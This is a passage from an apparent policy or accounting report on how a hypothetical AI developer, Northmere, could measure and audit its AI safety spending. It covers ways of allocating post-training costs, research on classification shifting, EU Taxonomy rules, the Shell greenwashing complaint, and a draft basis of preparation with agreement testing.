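To apply the charity rules, Northmere would treat safety as the programme and capability as fundraising, which is the default category. Anthropic's rule for ties also defaults to capability.

The purpose test transfers fairly well. Northmere could pass it by showing that it aimed its post-training at specific changes, such as refusing requests for help with biological weapons, and measured whether they happened. A general aim of "better answers" would fail, much as a charity's aim of educating people about a cause does. The pay test would also be useful, because Northmere would have to count the whole cost of post-training as capability spending if most of the team's pay depended on sales or customer ratings.

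The audience test has no obvious equivalent here, because nobody receives a mailing. The closest comparison may be how Northmere chooses its training questions. Choosing questions because paying customers often ask them is like mailing likely donors, while choosing them because a bad answer could hurt someone is like mailing people who need the advice. For the content test, an auditor could then check whether the training data and instructions to raters address those harms.

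Each calculation below starts with the $150 million, or 15%, that Northmere gets by counting all of its other safety lines, then adds the part of post-training costs that the method assigns to safety.

If post-training fails a test, Northmere adds nothing for it and reports 15%. This excludes even the costs that Northmere can trace entirely to safety, as with the charity's advice to parents.

Suppose those traceable costs are $12 million, for specialists who rate dangerous answers and for training runs that only teach refusals. Northmere could add only these to its safety total and count all the shared costs as capability spending, which gives $162 million, or 16.2%. The $12 million is the extra cost caused by safety alone, and an auditor could check it against invoices and compute logs. This approach isn't one of the three charity methods, because a charity would also divide the shared costs.

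Under the physical units method, Northmere could count preference comparisons, in which a rater chooses the better of two answers. If 20% of them concern harm, $30 million of the $150 million counts as safety spending, and the safety total is $180 million, or 18%. The auditor can count the comparisons but needs a rule for deciding which ones concern harm, since one answer about medication might be both more useful and less dangerous than the other.

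The count also ignores how much each comparison costs. A chemist might spend an hour on one, while another rater decides in ten seconds which reply is less rude. Suppose Northmere made a million comparisons, 200,000 of them about harm, and then added 250,000 very cheap ones about rudeness, which also count as harm. Harm's share of the comparisons would rise to 36%, and the cost assigned to safety would rise from $30 million to $54 million, although the work had barely changed. Counting raters' hours would reduce this problem but still ignore compute.

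Under the stand-alone cost method, Northmere would estimate what it would spend on post-training for each purpose alone. If safety alone would cost $40 million and usefulness alone $120 million, safety's share is a quarter of the combined $160 million. A quarter of the actual $150 million is $37.5 million, which brings total safety spending to $187.5 million, or 18.75%. The auditor would find this method the hardest to check, because Northmere has never run post-training for only one purpose and its own engineers would have to estimate the costs.

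Relative direct cost requires traceable costs for both purposes. If Northmere could trace $60 million to usefulness as well as the $12 million to safety, $78 million would be shared. Safety accounts for one sixth of the traceable costs, so it would bear $13 million of the shared amount, or $25 million in all. (For simplicity, the physical-units and stand-alone calculations treat the whole $150 million as shared.)

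| Method | Post-training counted as safety ($ million) | Total safety spending ($ million) | Share of R&D budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default to capability | 0 | 150 | 15% |
| Extra cost traceable to safety | 12 | 162 | 16.2% |
| Relative direct cost | 25 | 175 | 17.5% |
| Physical units | 30 | 180 | 18% |
| Stand-alone cost | 37.5 | 187.5 | 18.75% |

An auditor should compare the estimates with one another. If usefulness alone would cost $120 million, dropping safety should save Northmere $30 million, but the company traced only $12 million to safety. The other $18 million would have to come from shrinking shared work, for instance by using fewer raters. If Northmere can't explain how it would save that money, its $120 million estimate is probably too low.

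If the estimate is right, counting only $12 million as safety assigns $138 million to capability, which is more than it would cost to pursue usefulness alone. The method would then understate safety's share of the cost, but Northmere might accept this to get a figure based on invoices instead of hypothetical budgets.

All five results are far below the 30% that Northmere would report if it counted post-training in full. The choice of method still matters, because switching from traceable costs to stand-alone costs would raise the figure from 16.2% to 18.75% without any change in the work. The charity rule about consistency would help prevent such switching, as long as Northmere chose its method before seeing the results.

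### Where the comparison breaks down

Some lines in a charity's letter give advice and others ask for money, so a reader can tell which lines serve which purpose. Post-training is harder to divide. The same examples that teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something may make it both safer and more useful. Northmere can still divide the cost by a rule, but the result is partly a convention, so it would be misleading to present 18.75% as a measurement of the training data.

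The shared cost is also large compared with the figure it affects. Post-training costs as much as all of Northmere's other safety lines together. In PwC's example, by contrast, moving the entire fundraising column into programmes would raise the programme share only from 86.9% to 93.6%.

Charities also have a common set of functions and one body that writes the rules. The FASB has no equivalent requirement for a company to divide its research costs between safety and capability. The charity rules took a long time to develop. According to Journal of Accountancy, guidance responding to criticism of joint costs dates back to 1964, more than thirty years before SOP 98-2. A developer that borrowed the tests would benefit from that experience, but it would have to rewrite them for activities they were not designed to cover.

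Finally, Keating and colleagues could check charities' figures because telemarketers had filed their own reports with the states. No such public record exists for post-training. An auditor could ask to see the invoices Northmere receives from the companies that supply its raters and computing power, but an outside researcher could not use them to discover that Northmere had reclassified $20 million of product work as safety.

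## Preventing work from being relabelled as safety

Suppose Northmere splits its post-training costs by counting comparisons, and reports $180 million of safety spending, or 18% of its research and development budget. The next year it does the same work at the same cost, but reclassifies $45 million of general reliability engineering, such as preventing outages and fixing slow responses, from "everything else" to safety.

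| | Year one ($ million) | Year two ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 180 | 225 |
| Other research and development | 820 | 775 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safety share | 18% | 22.5% |

Readers would see safety spending rise 25%, although nobody at Northmere did anything differently. Moving a cost to a more flattering category without changing the total is called *classification shifting*. An auditor who checks the total against invoices, payroll and bank records will find no error, because Northmere did spend $1,000 million.

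The move may be honest, since Strauss and colleagues grouped reliability with safety when they counted papers, though Silva treated it as separate. If Northmere's published definition excludes reliability engineering, the $45 million is a large misstatement. If Northmere changes the definition first, $225 million is the correct figure, but comparing the resulting share with last year's 18% is misleading. Northmere therefore needs safeguards against both mislabelled work and changes to the definition.

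### How McVay tested for shifting

Most research on classification shifting concerns profits. Investors give more weight to core earnings, the profit from a company's ordinary business, than to special items, which are unusual or infrequent charges such as the cost of closing a factory. If a company hides an ordinary cost in a special item, its core earnings rise but its final profit doesn't change. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Borden had put $192 million of marketing costs into a restructuring charge.

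McVay (2006), in *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, used 76,901 annual observations of companies from 1989 to 2003 to test whether such shifting was widespread. Outsiders can't see which costs a company has moved, so McVay predicted each company's core earnings and checked whether companies with larger special charges reported higher core earnings than predicted.

In the study, core earnings are sales minus the cost of goods sold and selling, general and administrative expenses, before depreciation, as a share of sales. The prediction came from this equation:

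Core earnings = b0 + b1 × last year's core earnings + b2 × asset turnover + b3 × last year's accruals + b4 × this year's accruals + b5 × sales growth + b6 × sales growth if negative + error

Asset turnover is sales divided by average net operating assets. Accruals are profit minus cash from operations, as a share of sales. The b6 term allows for costs that fall more slowly when sales shrink than they rise when sales grow. McVay estimated the coefficients separately for each industry and year, leaving out the company whose earnings the equation would predict. The typical equation explained 78% of the variation in core earnings.

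The difference between reported and predicted core earnings is unexpected core earnings. McVay compared this with special charges, also as a share of sales:

Unexpected core earnings = a0 + a1 × special charges + error

If companies never shifted costs and the prediction had no bias, a1 should be about zero. McVay's estimate was a statistically significant 0.022, so core earnings were about $2.20 higher than predicted for every extra $100 of special charges. McVay took this to mean that about 2.2% of special charges were really ordinary operating costs. These costs averaged only $287,000 per company each year, but $1.66 million for companies whose special charges were at least 5% of sales.

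McVay found that core earnings fell back relative to expectations the next year, by about $1 for each $100 of special charges. This is consistent with companies hiding ordinary costs in special charges, because those costs come back the next year. An innocent explanation for the original pattern is that closing an unprofitable factory creates a special charge and also makes the rest of the business more profitable, but that improvement should last. The fall in core earnings was larger, about $2.60 per $100, at companies with no special charge in the second year. There was no fall on average at companies that had another special charge, and so another chance to hide costs.

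Two further results support this interpretation. McVay read the accounts behind 190 observations of large companies and separated charges in which companies could easily hide ordinary costs, such as restructuring, from those in which they couldn't, such as a loss on selling a building. Only the first kind was associated with unexpectedly high core earnings. Shifting also appeared greatest among the companies for which it was most useful, fast-growing ones that had only just met analysts' profit forecasts. For them, the estimate rose from 2.2% of special charges to 16.2%.

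### The problem with accruals

McVay acknowledged that the prediction equation can produce evidence of shifting where none has occurred, because this year's accruals include part of the special charge.

Suppose a company with sales of $100 million writes $10 million off the value of a building and shifts no costs. The write-off lowers accruals by 10% of sales but does not change core earnings. The median value of b4 was 0.18, so the equation lowers predicted core earnings by 1.8% of sales. If the write-off is unrelated to the performance of the ordinary business, that prediction is too low, and the company appears to have beaten it by $1.8 million.

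When McVay removed accruals from the equation, a1 changed from 0.022 to −0.174, the opposite sign from the one shifting would produce. Removing only a rough estimate of the accruals in special charges gave −0.032. McVay's explanation was that companies with large special charges are often in serious trouble, and without accruals the equation overestimates their core earnings. This is plausible, because the sign became positive again for companies without core losses. Even so, a result that changes sign when one variable is removed is weak evidence of how much shifting takes place.

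Fan, Barua and colleagues (2010), in *Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting*, dealt with the problem by leaving current accruals out of the equation and using share returns to control for performance. They still found evidence of shifting in quarterly data, particularly in the fourth quarter. Struggling companies also temporarily cut costs such as advertising, which raises core earnings for a year and could be mistaken for shifting. The conference paper *Classification Shifting* adjusted for such cuts and still found shifting. Abdalla and Clubb, in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*, offer another model that tests for the bias from accruals.

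*Earnings management using discontinued operations* (Barua, Lin and Sbaraglia, 2010) found evidence that companies also moved operating costs into the results of businesses they were selling or closing. Together with the enforcement cases, these studies are good evidence that companies shift costs between categories, though how much they shift remains uncertain.

Safety spending may be closer to profit measures that companies define for themselves. *A Decade Later* (2026) reports that managers have become more likely to exclude costs from such measures, including costs that recur every year. These exclusions don't necessarily break any rule, since the company chooses the definition, so auditors need to check the definition as well as the arithmetic.

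### Shifting into and out of research and development

Research and development is also an attractive category for relabelled costs, because investors tend to treat it as an investment in future products. Shen (2013), in *Over-Reporting of R&D by Classification Shifting within Core Earnings*, studied US public companies from 1975 to 2011. When a company's research spending was higher than expected, its other operating costs tended to be lower than expected, which is what relabelling would produce.

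A fixed overall budget could produce the same result, since more money for research would leave less for everything else. Shen tested this by repeating the comparison with other types of cost. If budgets were fixed, unusually high administrative costs should also have gone with unusually low spending elsewhere, but they went with unusually high spending. The apparent shifting was stronger when managers were close to retirement, when profits missed forecasts, and in the fourth quarter. This is a working paper and its evidence is indirect, but Shen also describes a case where the SEC found that MaxWorldwide had reported $26 million of ordinary operating costs as research and development over two years, and had done no real research in that time.

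Technology companies have a further reason to do this, because moving costs from cost of sales to research raises their gross margin (sales minus cost of sales, as a share of sales). *The impact of R&D classification shifting in high-technology industries* found that such shifting made companies more likely to meet gross-margin benchmarks. These companies' later research productivity was lower, presumably in part because some of the reported research never took place. Relabelling could similarly make safety research look less productive than it was. If Northmere's $180 million of safety work produced the same results in both years, its results per reported dollar would fall by 20% in year two.

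A company can also raise its safety share by shrinking the research budget, which is the denominator. Northmere could leave its safety spending at $180 million and move $200 million of product work from research and development to cost of sales. The research budget would fall to $800 million and the safety share would rise to 22.5%, the same share it would have reached by relabelling the reliability engineering. A reader who checked only the safety total would miss this. The move would also lower Northmere's gross margin, so investors' attention to margins might discourage it.

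### What applies to AI developers

These studies show that relabelling is a risk, but none of them examined AI developers' safety spending, so they are not evidence that any developer has done it. Developers have a similar incentive, however, because a higher share might help them keep a pledge, improve a rating or comply with a law.

Northmere gives up nothing by relabelling reliability engineering as safety work, and can do it again every year. By contrast, a company that brings forward sales to improve this year's profit has fewer sales next year, and one that cuts research may lose future products.

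McVay suggests that auditors may miss shifting because the choice of category can be subjective, invoices and other records may be too general to settle it, and auditors may make less effort when the final profit doesn't change. The last reason applies to an audit of Northmere's full accounts but much less to an engagement on its safety figure, because shifting does change that figure.

McVay's statistical test, however, is of little use for AI safety spending. It required at least 15 companies in each industry and year, but the Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine AI developers. There is also no long series of comparable safety figures. Nor can the test reliably show whether a particular company has relabelled costs, because special charges explained only 0.03% of the variation in unexpected core earnings.

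Even with enough data, the fall in the second year would probably be missing. McVay's method detects temporary shifting, but Northmere could count reliability engineering as safety permanently. Its reported safety share would then rise once and stay there, as it would after a lasting increase in safety work. A practitioner therefore has to examine the developer's own records.

### Safeguards

**Northmere should record every project's purpose before spending money on it.** It already needs a dated record of purpose for activities that could serve safety or another aim. Each project's record should be dated and include the project's category and any later edits. The record for the reliability engineering would then show that the work was meant to prevent outages and slow responses.

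Managers could still label existing work as "safety" in the following year's approvals. To limit this, a continuing project should keep its category unless someone formally changes it. The practitioner can look for projects that Northmere closed and reopened under a safety code with the same staff and tasks, and treat them as reclassifications too.

**Companies should keep a log of reclassifications.** Each entry should give the amount, the old and new categories, the reason, the date, and who requested and approved the change. The log should include moves out of safety and moves into or out of the research budget, because both affect the safety share. It should also include changes to the rules for dividing costs. If Northmere divided its post-training costs by estimating stand-alone costs instead of counting comparisons, its reported safety spending would rise by $7.5 million without any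 project changing category.

A log also helps the practitioner see the combined effect of small changes. Forty-five moves of $1 million might each look trivial beside a $180 million figure, but together they would raise it by a quarter. The practitioner should add up the moves in each direction and ask for an explanation if nearly all increase the safety share, or if many occur just before year-end. The practitioner also needs to compare the two years' project lists to find moves missing from the log.

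If Northmere wants to count reliability engineering as safety spending this year, it should restate last year's figure to include the same work. Both years then show $225 million and 22.5%, and the apparent growth disappears. Northmere should still show the original 18% so readers can see that it changed its rules.

Restatement also separates growth from relabelling when both occur. If reliability engineering had cost only $30 million in year one, the restated figure for that year would be $210 million. Safety spending under the new definition would have grown by $15 million, or about 7%, instead of the headline 25%. If Northmere's year-one records aren't detailed enough to restate that year, it can calculate year-two spending under both definitions and compare the old-definition result with the original year-one figure.

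**Companies should publish a bridge between the two totals.** A bridge is a short table that starts with last year's reported figure, lists each reason for the change, and ends with this year's. In the second column below, Northmere also adds $20 million of new evaluations and finishes a $5 million interpretability project.

| | Relabelling only ($ million) | Relabelling and real changes ($ million) |
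|---|---|---|
| Year one as reported | 180 | 180 |
| Reliability engineering moved into safety | +45 | +45 |
| New evaluations | 0 | +20 |
| Completed interpretability project | 0 | −5 |
| Year two as reported | 225 | 240 |

In the second case, safety spending appears to rise by $60 million, but only $15 million of that comes from changes in the work. Northmere should prepare a similar bridge for the research budget. Otherwise, it could raise the safety share by shrinking the denominator without readers noticing. Both bridges should list price changes on their own line, since cheaper chips can change spending even when the work stays the same.

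**Someone who isn't judged on the safety spending figure should approve reclassifications.** A senior accountant who reports to the board's audit committee would be a good choice, with a technical specialist to explain the work. The head of safety would be less suitable because a reclassification makes that person's department look larger. An executive whose bonus depends on meeting the safety pledge would be worse still.

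Complete independence may be impossible at a company where nearly everyone owns stock. The approver should therefore record the reasons for each decision, including refusals, so that the practitioner can judge whether Northmere treated similar projects alike. If the approver accepted the reliability engineering but rejected identical work that would have lowered the share, the approver would need a convincing explanation.

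### Real changes made to meet a target

A target can also lead a developer to do more safety work, which is normally the reason for setting one. Northmere could reach 22.5% in at least four ways:

| What Northmere does | Safety ($ million) | Research budget ($ million) | What changes in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves reliability engineering into safety | 225 | 1,000 | Nothing |
| Moves $200 million of product work to cost of sales | 180 | 800 | Nothing |
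| Replaces $45 million of product research with new evaluations | 225 | 1,000 | More safety work and less product research |
| Cancels $200 million of product research | 180 | 800 | Less product research, with no more safety work |

The best evidence on how companies respond to this kind of target comes from InnoCom, a Chinese tax programme. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies how it affected manufacturers. From 2008, a company could pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25% if, among other conditions, its research and development spending reached a set share of sales. The threshold was 3% for large companies, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones.

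Many companies reported research spending at or just above their threshold. Large foreign-owned companies began to cluster at 3% only after the 2008 reform removed their other tax breaks, so the clusters are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Chinese companies report research as part of their administrative expenses. If they were relabelling office costs as research, their other administrative expenses should drop at the threshold. Chen and colleagues found that among large companies, these other expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research needed to qualify. Using this and other patterns in a model of companies' decisions, they estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research on average. But real research spending also increased.

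The researchers note that the drop could have other causes. Some companies may really have moved resources from administration to research, and others may have started recording research they had overlooked. Northmere could make the same argument if a target led it to look more carefully for safety work. Restating year one would help test this, because work that Northmere had overlooked should appear in both years.

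Practitioners shouldn't apply the 24.2% figure to AI developers, whose incentives and accounts are very different. The clustering is more useful as a warning. If a law required a third of research spending to go to safety and Northmere reported 33.4%, a practitioner should look closely at late reclassifications. That figure wouldn't prove relabelling, since a company can also plan its spending to meet a legal minimum.

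The form of the target also affects which developers have reason to relabel work. If the requirement is one third, a developer at 32% has a strong reason to relabel a little work, while a developer at 5% would have to relabel so much that it might not try. A reward that grew with each dollar of safety spending would give both some reason to relabel. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a threshold could work better than such a reward when relabelling was common, because the government could concentrate its checks on fewer companies. This advantage would be smaller for AI, since a regulator could probably examine every large developer.

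To separate real changes from relabelling, the practitioner should look at what people and computers did. New evaluations should leave records of computing jobs, test results and perhaps new contracts. OpenAI gave staff transfers as one reason for the growth in its safety workweeks. Such a transfer is a real change if the researchers took on different tasks. If a Northmere engineer fixed outages in both years, moving her to a team with "safety" in its name changed only the label.

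Real spending can still be wasteful. Northmere might find in December that it was $10 million short of a target and spend that amount repeating evaluations whose results it already had. If the definition covers evaluations, the $10 million counts. But Northmere could disclose its spending by quarter, so that readers could see the sudden increase and ask what it paid for.

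## Writing the published rules for the figure

The safeguards against relabelling only work if Northmere has written rules for what each category contains. Without them, nobody can say that a project is misclassified. Companies usually publish such rules in a short document called a *basis of preparation*, which explains how they define and calculate a figure. The practitioner then uses this document as the criteria.

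This is normal for figures that no accounting standard defines. ICAEW lists a company's own calculation methods among the usual criteria for performance targets, and accepts either an outside method or the company's own for greenhouse gas emissions. It doesn't consider even ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used information security standard, suitable for assurance until the company has turned it into specific objectives. So a developer that borrowed someone else's definition of safety spending would probably still need a basis of preparation to explain how it applied that definition to its own ledger.

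The practitioner then names the document and its date in the assurance report. For Northmere, a positive opinion might read: "In our opinion, Northmere prepared its AI safety spending figure of $180 million for 2026, in all material respects, in accordance with its Basis of Preparation, version 1.0, dated 15 December 2025." If Northmere rewrites its rules the following March, readers can tell from the date which version the practitioner used.

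The old version also has to stay online. The AICPA's 2018 guide *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review Engagements* says that criteria on a company's website must remain available for as long as the figure and the assurance report do. It suggests making this a term of the engagement and having the practitioner and the company agree on how the company will report changes to web pages, which it could otherwise edit without the practitioner's knowledge.

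### What the rules have to settle

The AICPA wrote its guide for sustainability reports, but most of the guide's questions about boundaries, estimates and comparisons over time apply equally to safety spending.

| Item | What Northmere has to decide |
|---|---|
| Definition | Which activities count, and what evidence a project needs |
| Organisational boundary | Which subsidiaries and joint ventures to include, and how much of their spending |
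| Period | The first and last day, and whether a cost counts when Northmere pays it or when it uses what it bought |
| Data sources | Which payroll records, compute logs and invoices supply the amounts |
| Estimates | How to fill gaps in the records, and how to describe the uncertainty |
| Restatement | When to recalculate earlier years |
| Exclusions | Which costs readers might expect to find in the figure but won't |

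The organisational boundary is easy to overlook. Suppose Northmere owned 60% of a smaller laboratory that spent $10 million on safety evaluations. Northmere could count all $10 million because it controls the laboratory, or only its $6 million share. The AICPA describes both approaches as common. Northmere would have to treat the laboratory's total research costs the same way in the denominator.

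The AICPA distinguishes measurement uncertainty in an estimate from error. If Northmere estimates part of a cost from a sample, some uncertainty will remain however carefully the practitioner checks it. If the uncertainty is large, the company should disclose it, preferably as a range of reasonable outcomes, because a range of all possible outcomes would be too wide to be useful. High uncertainty doesn't necessarily make the criteria unsuitable. But if Northmere knows it counted a team's salaries twice, it can't describe that error as uncertainty.

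### The EU Taxonomy

The European Union has tried to define spending by its purpose, in much more detail than any AI developer has. The EU Taxonomy is a legal classification of environmentally sustainable activities. Companies it covers report how much of their turnover, capital expenditure (mostly spending on long-lasting assets) and operating expenditure (running costs) relates to such activities.

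An activity is *eligible* if it is on the Taxonomy's list. It is *aligned* only if it also passes detailed screening criteria. According to Debevoise's *Taxonomy Reporting Following EU Omnibus Review* (2026), an aligned activity must contribute substantially to one environmental objective, do no significant harm to any other, and meet minimum safeguards on human rights. A wind farm is an eligible activity, but it might not be aligned if it badly damaged a wildlife habitat.

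Rules for safety spending could use the same two steps. Dangerous-capability evaluations might be eligible, but an evaluation would count as aligned only if it passed a further test, such as whether its results go to a committee that can delay a release. A rule against significant harm might exclude an evaluation whose questions the product team later used to make a model better at cyberattacks. If a developer published both the eligible and the aligned amounts, readers could see how much eligible spending failed the other conditions.

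The Taxonomy also fixes its denominators. PwC's *Content of KPIs to be disclosed by non-financial undertakings*, a copy of the rules from before this year's changes, limits the OpEx denominator to listed types of cost, including research and development, building renovation and short-term leases, so a company can't improve its percentage by choosing a smaller base. The same text requires a company that counts CapEx under a plan to make an activity qualify later to restate its published figure if the plan fails to meet the conditions. A developer that counted the cost of a new evaluation centre before it opened would need a similar rule.

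This level of detail creates a lot of work, and the EU has reduced the requirements. The European Commission adopted amendments in July 2025 that entered into force on 28 January 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus update EU Taxonomy Delegated Act enters into force*. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, non-financial companies don't have to assess activities that together make up less than 10% of the turnover or CapEx denominator. They can also omit the OpEx measure if OpEx isn't material to them, according to Grant Thornton's *Update on sustainability reporting in Europe*. *Sustainability delegated act on the Taxonomy Regulation in the Official Journal*, from WPK, the German chamber of auditors, estimates that the changes cut data points by about 64% for non-financial companies and 89% for financial ones.

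Reporting will also be mandatory for fewer companies. EY's *EU adopts major reforms to streamline CSRD sustainability reporting* describes a new directive that limits mandatory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, and the Taxonomy follows the same scope. The Taxonomy Regulation itself did not change, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026). But the definitions may change again, because the European Commission's April notice, *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2026), confirms that the Commission still plans to review all the screening criteria.

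Northmere shouldn't copy the 10% threshold. It would let the company leave almost $100 million of its research budget unassessed, which is more than half of its $180 million safety figure. The threshold makes more sense for deciding whether a minor business line is worth examining than for auditing a reported category that is only 18% of that budget.

The Commission's guidance on switching to new rules is more useful. Companies could choose between the old and new rules for the 2025 financial year, and the Commission asks them to state which they used. A company that adopts the new rules shows last year's percentage as originally published and explains that the method has changed. Recalculating the old percentage is optional, but Northmere should make it compulsory.

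The EU also lets banks and other financial companies skip the detailed reporting until the end of 2027, but only if they don't claim that their activities are Taxonomy-aligned. A regulator could similarly let AI developers choose between publishing their safety spending under the rules and not advertising it.

### Shell's "Renewables and Energy Solutions"

Shell's 2021 annual report contained two figures that a reader could easily have taken for its spending on renewable energy. The company put $2.4 billion of its $19.7 billion capital expenditure, or 12%, into a segment called "Renewables and Energy Solutions". Its EU Taxonomy disclosure listed $288 million, or 1.5%, for solar power, wind power and the installation and repair of renewable energy technologies.

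In its *Complaint requesting an investigation into apparent greenwashing by Shell plc* (2023), Global Witness, a campaign group that also owned Shell shares, asked the SEC to investigate the difference. The segment included the marketing and trading of natural gas, along with electricity trading, hydrogen, carbon credits and carbon capture. Global Witness argued that gas was neither renewable nor an energy solution, and that the segment's name could mislead investors.

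The complaint does not establish how much of the $2.4 billion went to gas, because Shell didn't publish a breakdown. The 1.5% also probably understates Shell's total spending on low-carbon energy. Shell objected in its annual report that the Taxonomy figures left out trading, joint ventures and early-stage businesses. Still, the World Benchmarking Alliance separately raised the same concern about the segment. Its *Shell PLC* (2023) put the segment's 2022 spending at $3.5 billion, about 14% of Shell's capital expenditure, and noted that it included trading in pipeline gas, which is not considered low-carbon.

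Shell rejected the accusations, saying it was confident that its disclosures were "fully compliant with all SEC and other reporting requirements" (Euronews, 2023). That could be true even if the segment's name misled people. Accounting rules for segments are meant to let investors see a business as its managers see it, so a segment can properly contain very different activities if the company manages them together. Global Witness disputed that Shell's segment met even this standard, partly because Shell had given renewable generation its own executive.

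Shell had also told investors in its results presentation that the segment included gas marketing and trading. Even so, Global Witness found a New York Times article that mistakenly described the $2 billion to $3 billion a year Shell planned to spend on the segment as investment in renewable energy, such as wind and solar, and clean power facilities. BP avoided much of this confusion by publishing separate amounts for 2021, $3.18 billion for gas and $1.56 billion for low-carbon energy.

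The SEC has made no known public decision on the complaint. In the summer of 2024, it dissolved the task force that had received the complaint. *The Ups And Downs Of SEC's Now-Dissolved ESG Task Force* (Dawson, Severson and Duffy, 2024) describes the task force's major cases, and Shell is not among them. The Shell case is therefore good evidence that a category name can mislead readers, but not that Shell broke the law.

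Dawson and colleagues also describe two SEC actions that are relevant to naming a figure. The first is a rule that investment funds whose names suggest a theme must put at least 80% of their assets into it. Northmere would fail a comparable test if it called its $180 million "safety research", because only $50 million of it, or 28%, is for research and evaluations. The second is a $1.5 million penalty that Keurig paid over an omission in its annual reports. The reports described tests showing that its coffee pods could be recycled, but didn't mention that two large recycling companies had told Keurig they wouldn't accept the pods.

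### A draft for Northmere

The draft below fits on about a page. The reasons after each clause would not be part of the published document. Northmere would also publish a longer manual with examples of difficult projects.

> **Northmere Basis of Preparation for AI Safety Spending, version 1.0, 15 December 2025**
>
> **1. Figure and period.** Northmere reports its spending from 1 January to 31 December 2026 on three lines of work. "AI safety spending" means the total of these three lines. Wherever Northmere publishes the total, it publishes the spending on each line beside it.

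The last sentence is there because of Shell. Most people who see the 18% figure will never open the basis of preparation, so the breakdown has to appear with it. Northmere dated the document before the year began so that it couldn't choose the rules after seeing the results.

> **2. Organisation.** The figure includes all the spending of Northmere and the companies it controls. It excludes companies that Northmere does not control.

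This matches the way companies normally combine their subsidiaries in their accounts, so the practitioner can compare the list of companies with the audited accounts.

> **3. Research and evaluations.** Northmere counts alignment and interpretability research, dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming. Each project needs an approval record, dated before work began, that names the safety question it addresses. Evaluations and red-teaming count only if the results go to the committee that can delay a release.

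The approval record and the committee rule work like the Taxonomy's screening criteria. An interpretability project that aimed only to make a model faster would be on the list but would still fail these checks.

> **4. Security and misuse monitoring.** Northmere counts the cost of protecting its models and computer systems, including ordinary company security, and of detecting and blocking harmful use of its models. It separately states how much it spent on controls that specifically protect model weights.

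This clause is the most generous because it counts all $60 million of security spending, not just the $20 million for controls around the weights. Northmere can defend the broader line if its name is accurate and readers have enough information to reduce it. A reader who accepts only the weight controls from the security line and rejects the post-training line can subtract $70 million to get a stricter total of $110 million, or 11%.

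> **5. Share of post-training.** Northmere multiplies the total cost of post-training by the share of preference comparisons that concern harm. A comparison concerns harm if the rater had written instructions to judge whether an answer could help with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud or self-harm, or could deceive the user. Northmere estimates the share from a random sample and publishes the sample size and margin of error.

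The clause refers to the rater's instructions because a practitioner can read them, whereas two people might disagree about whether a particular answer seems harmful. The list deliberately omits rudeness because comparisons about it are cheap enough to inflate the count.

Suppose Northmere samples 2,000 comparisons and finds that 400 concern harm. The estimated share is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. Applying that share to the $150 million cost gives an estimate of $30 million, with a range of about $27.4 million to $32.6 million. This range reflects only sampling error. Other methods of dividing the same cost gave figures from $12 million to $37.5 million, so Northmere should also disclose that the choice of method affects the estimate more than sampling error does.

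> **6. Denominator.** Northmere divides the total by research and development expense in its audited accounts. If the accounts record any of the three lines elsewhere, Northmere adds that cost to the denominator.

The second sentence keeps the share at 18% even if Northmere's accountants move the $40 million of misuse monitoring to operating costs. Without it, the move would raise the share to 18.75%. The clause doesn't stop Northmere from moving ordinary product work out of the research budget, so clause 9 has to cover that.

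> **7. Records and shared costs.** Amounts come from payroll, timesheets, compute logs and supplier invoices. Northmere charges every project the year's average cost per chip-hour. Northmere counts each cost in only one line.

Without an average price, Northmere could assign its newest and most expensive chips to safety in its accounts and its cheapest to everything else. The rule against double counting matters for work like red-teaming a security system, which fits both clause 3 and clause 4.

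> **8. Exclusions.** The figure excludes reliability engineering, tests of ordinary product quality, research on discrimination, legal and lobbying costs, and money that Northmere has promised but not spent.

Some of these exclusions are debatable, especially excluding research on discrimination, which many people would call safety research. Naming it at least lets those readers see that the figure doesn't cover it. Because the rules exclude reliability engineering, the $45 million relabelling would be a misstatement.

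> **9. Changes.** Northmere changes these rules only from the start of a financial year. It then restates the previous year's figure and publishes the reasons for each difference. It does the same if it moves costs into or out of research and development. Earlier versions remain on its website.

The AICPA suggests that when criteria allow a choice of methods, the practitioner should consider whether the company's choice shows bias and whether it matches the previous year's. The practitioner can check the choice against this clause. The clause also covers the denominator, so Northmere would have to explain moving $200 million of product work to cost of sales.

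> **10. Limits.** This figure measures what Northmere spent, not how safe its models are. Northmere's chief accounting officer is responsible for applying these rules.

Under this document, Northmere would publish the following table next to any statement of the 18%:

| Line | Amount ($ million) | Share of research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Research and evaluations | 50 | 5% |
| Security and misuse monitoring (weight controls: 20) | 100 | 10% |
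| Share of post-training (estimated from a sample) | 30 | 3% |
| **AI safety spending** | **180** | **18%** |

More than half of the total comes from security and monitoring. Someone who assumed that 18% of Northmere's researchers were studying how to control AI would see the mistake immediately, but many people will still hear only the percentage.

### Testing the draft before using it

Northmere should test the draft before publishing it, because a rule that seems clear to its author may not be clear to others. It can give two teams the same records for 200 projects from an earlier year and ask each to decide which projects count as safety, without seeing the other's answers. One team could come from Northmere's finance department and the other from outside the company.

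Suppose each team marks 40 projects as safety in the first round, but only 25 projects are on both lists. The matching totals make the teams' agreement look closer than it is.

| | First draft | After redrafting |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams mark as safety | 25 | 36 |
| Only the first team does | 15 | 4 |
| Only the second team does | 15 | 4 |
| Neither team does | 145 | 156 |
| Agreement | 85% | 96% |
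| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.875 |

In the first round, the teams gave the same answer for 170 of the 200 projects, or 85%. High agreement is easy to reach here because most projects plainly have nothing to do with safety. Even two teams that each picked 40 projects at random would agree on most of the list.

Cohen's kappa, which Silva used to compare two language models' labels, corrects for this:

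kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

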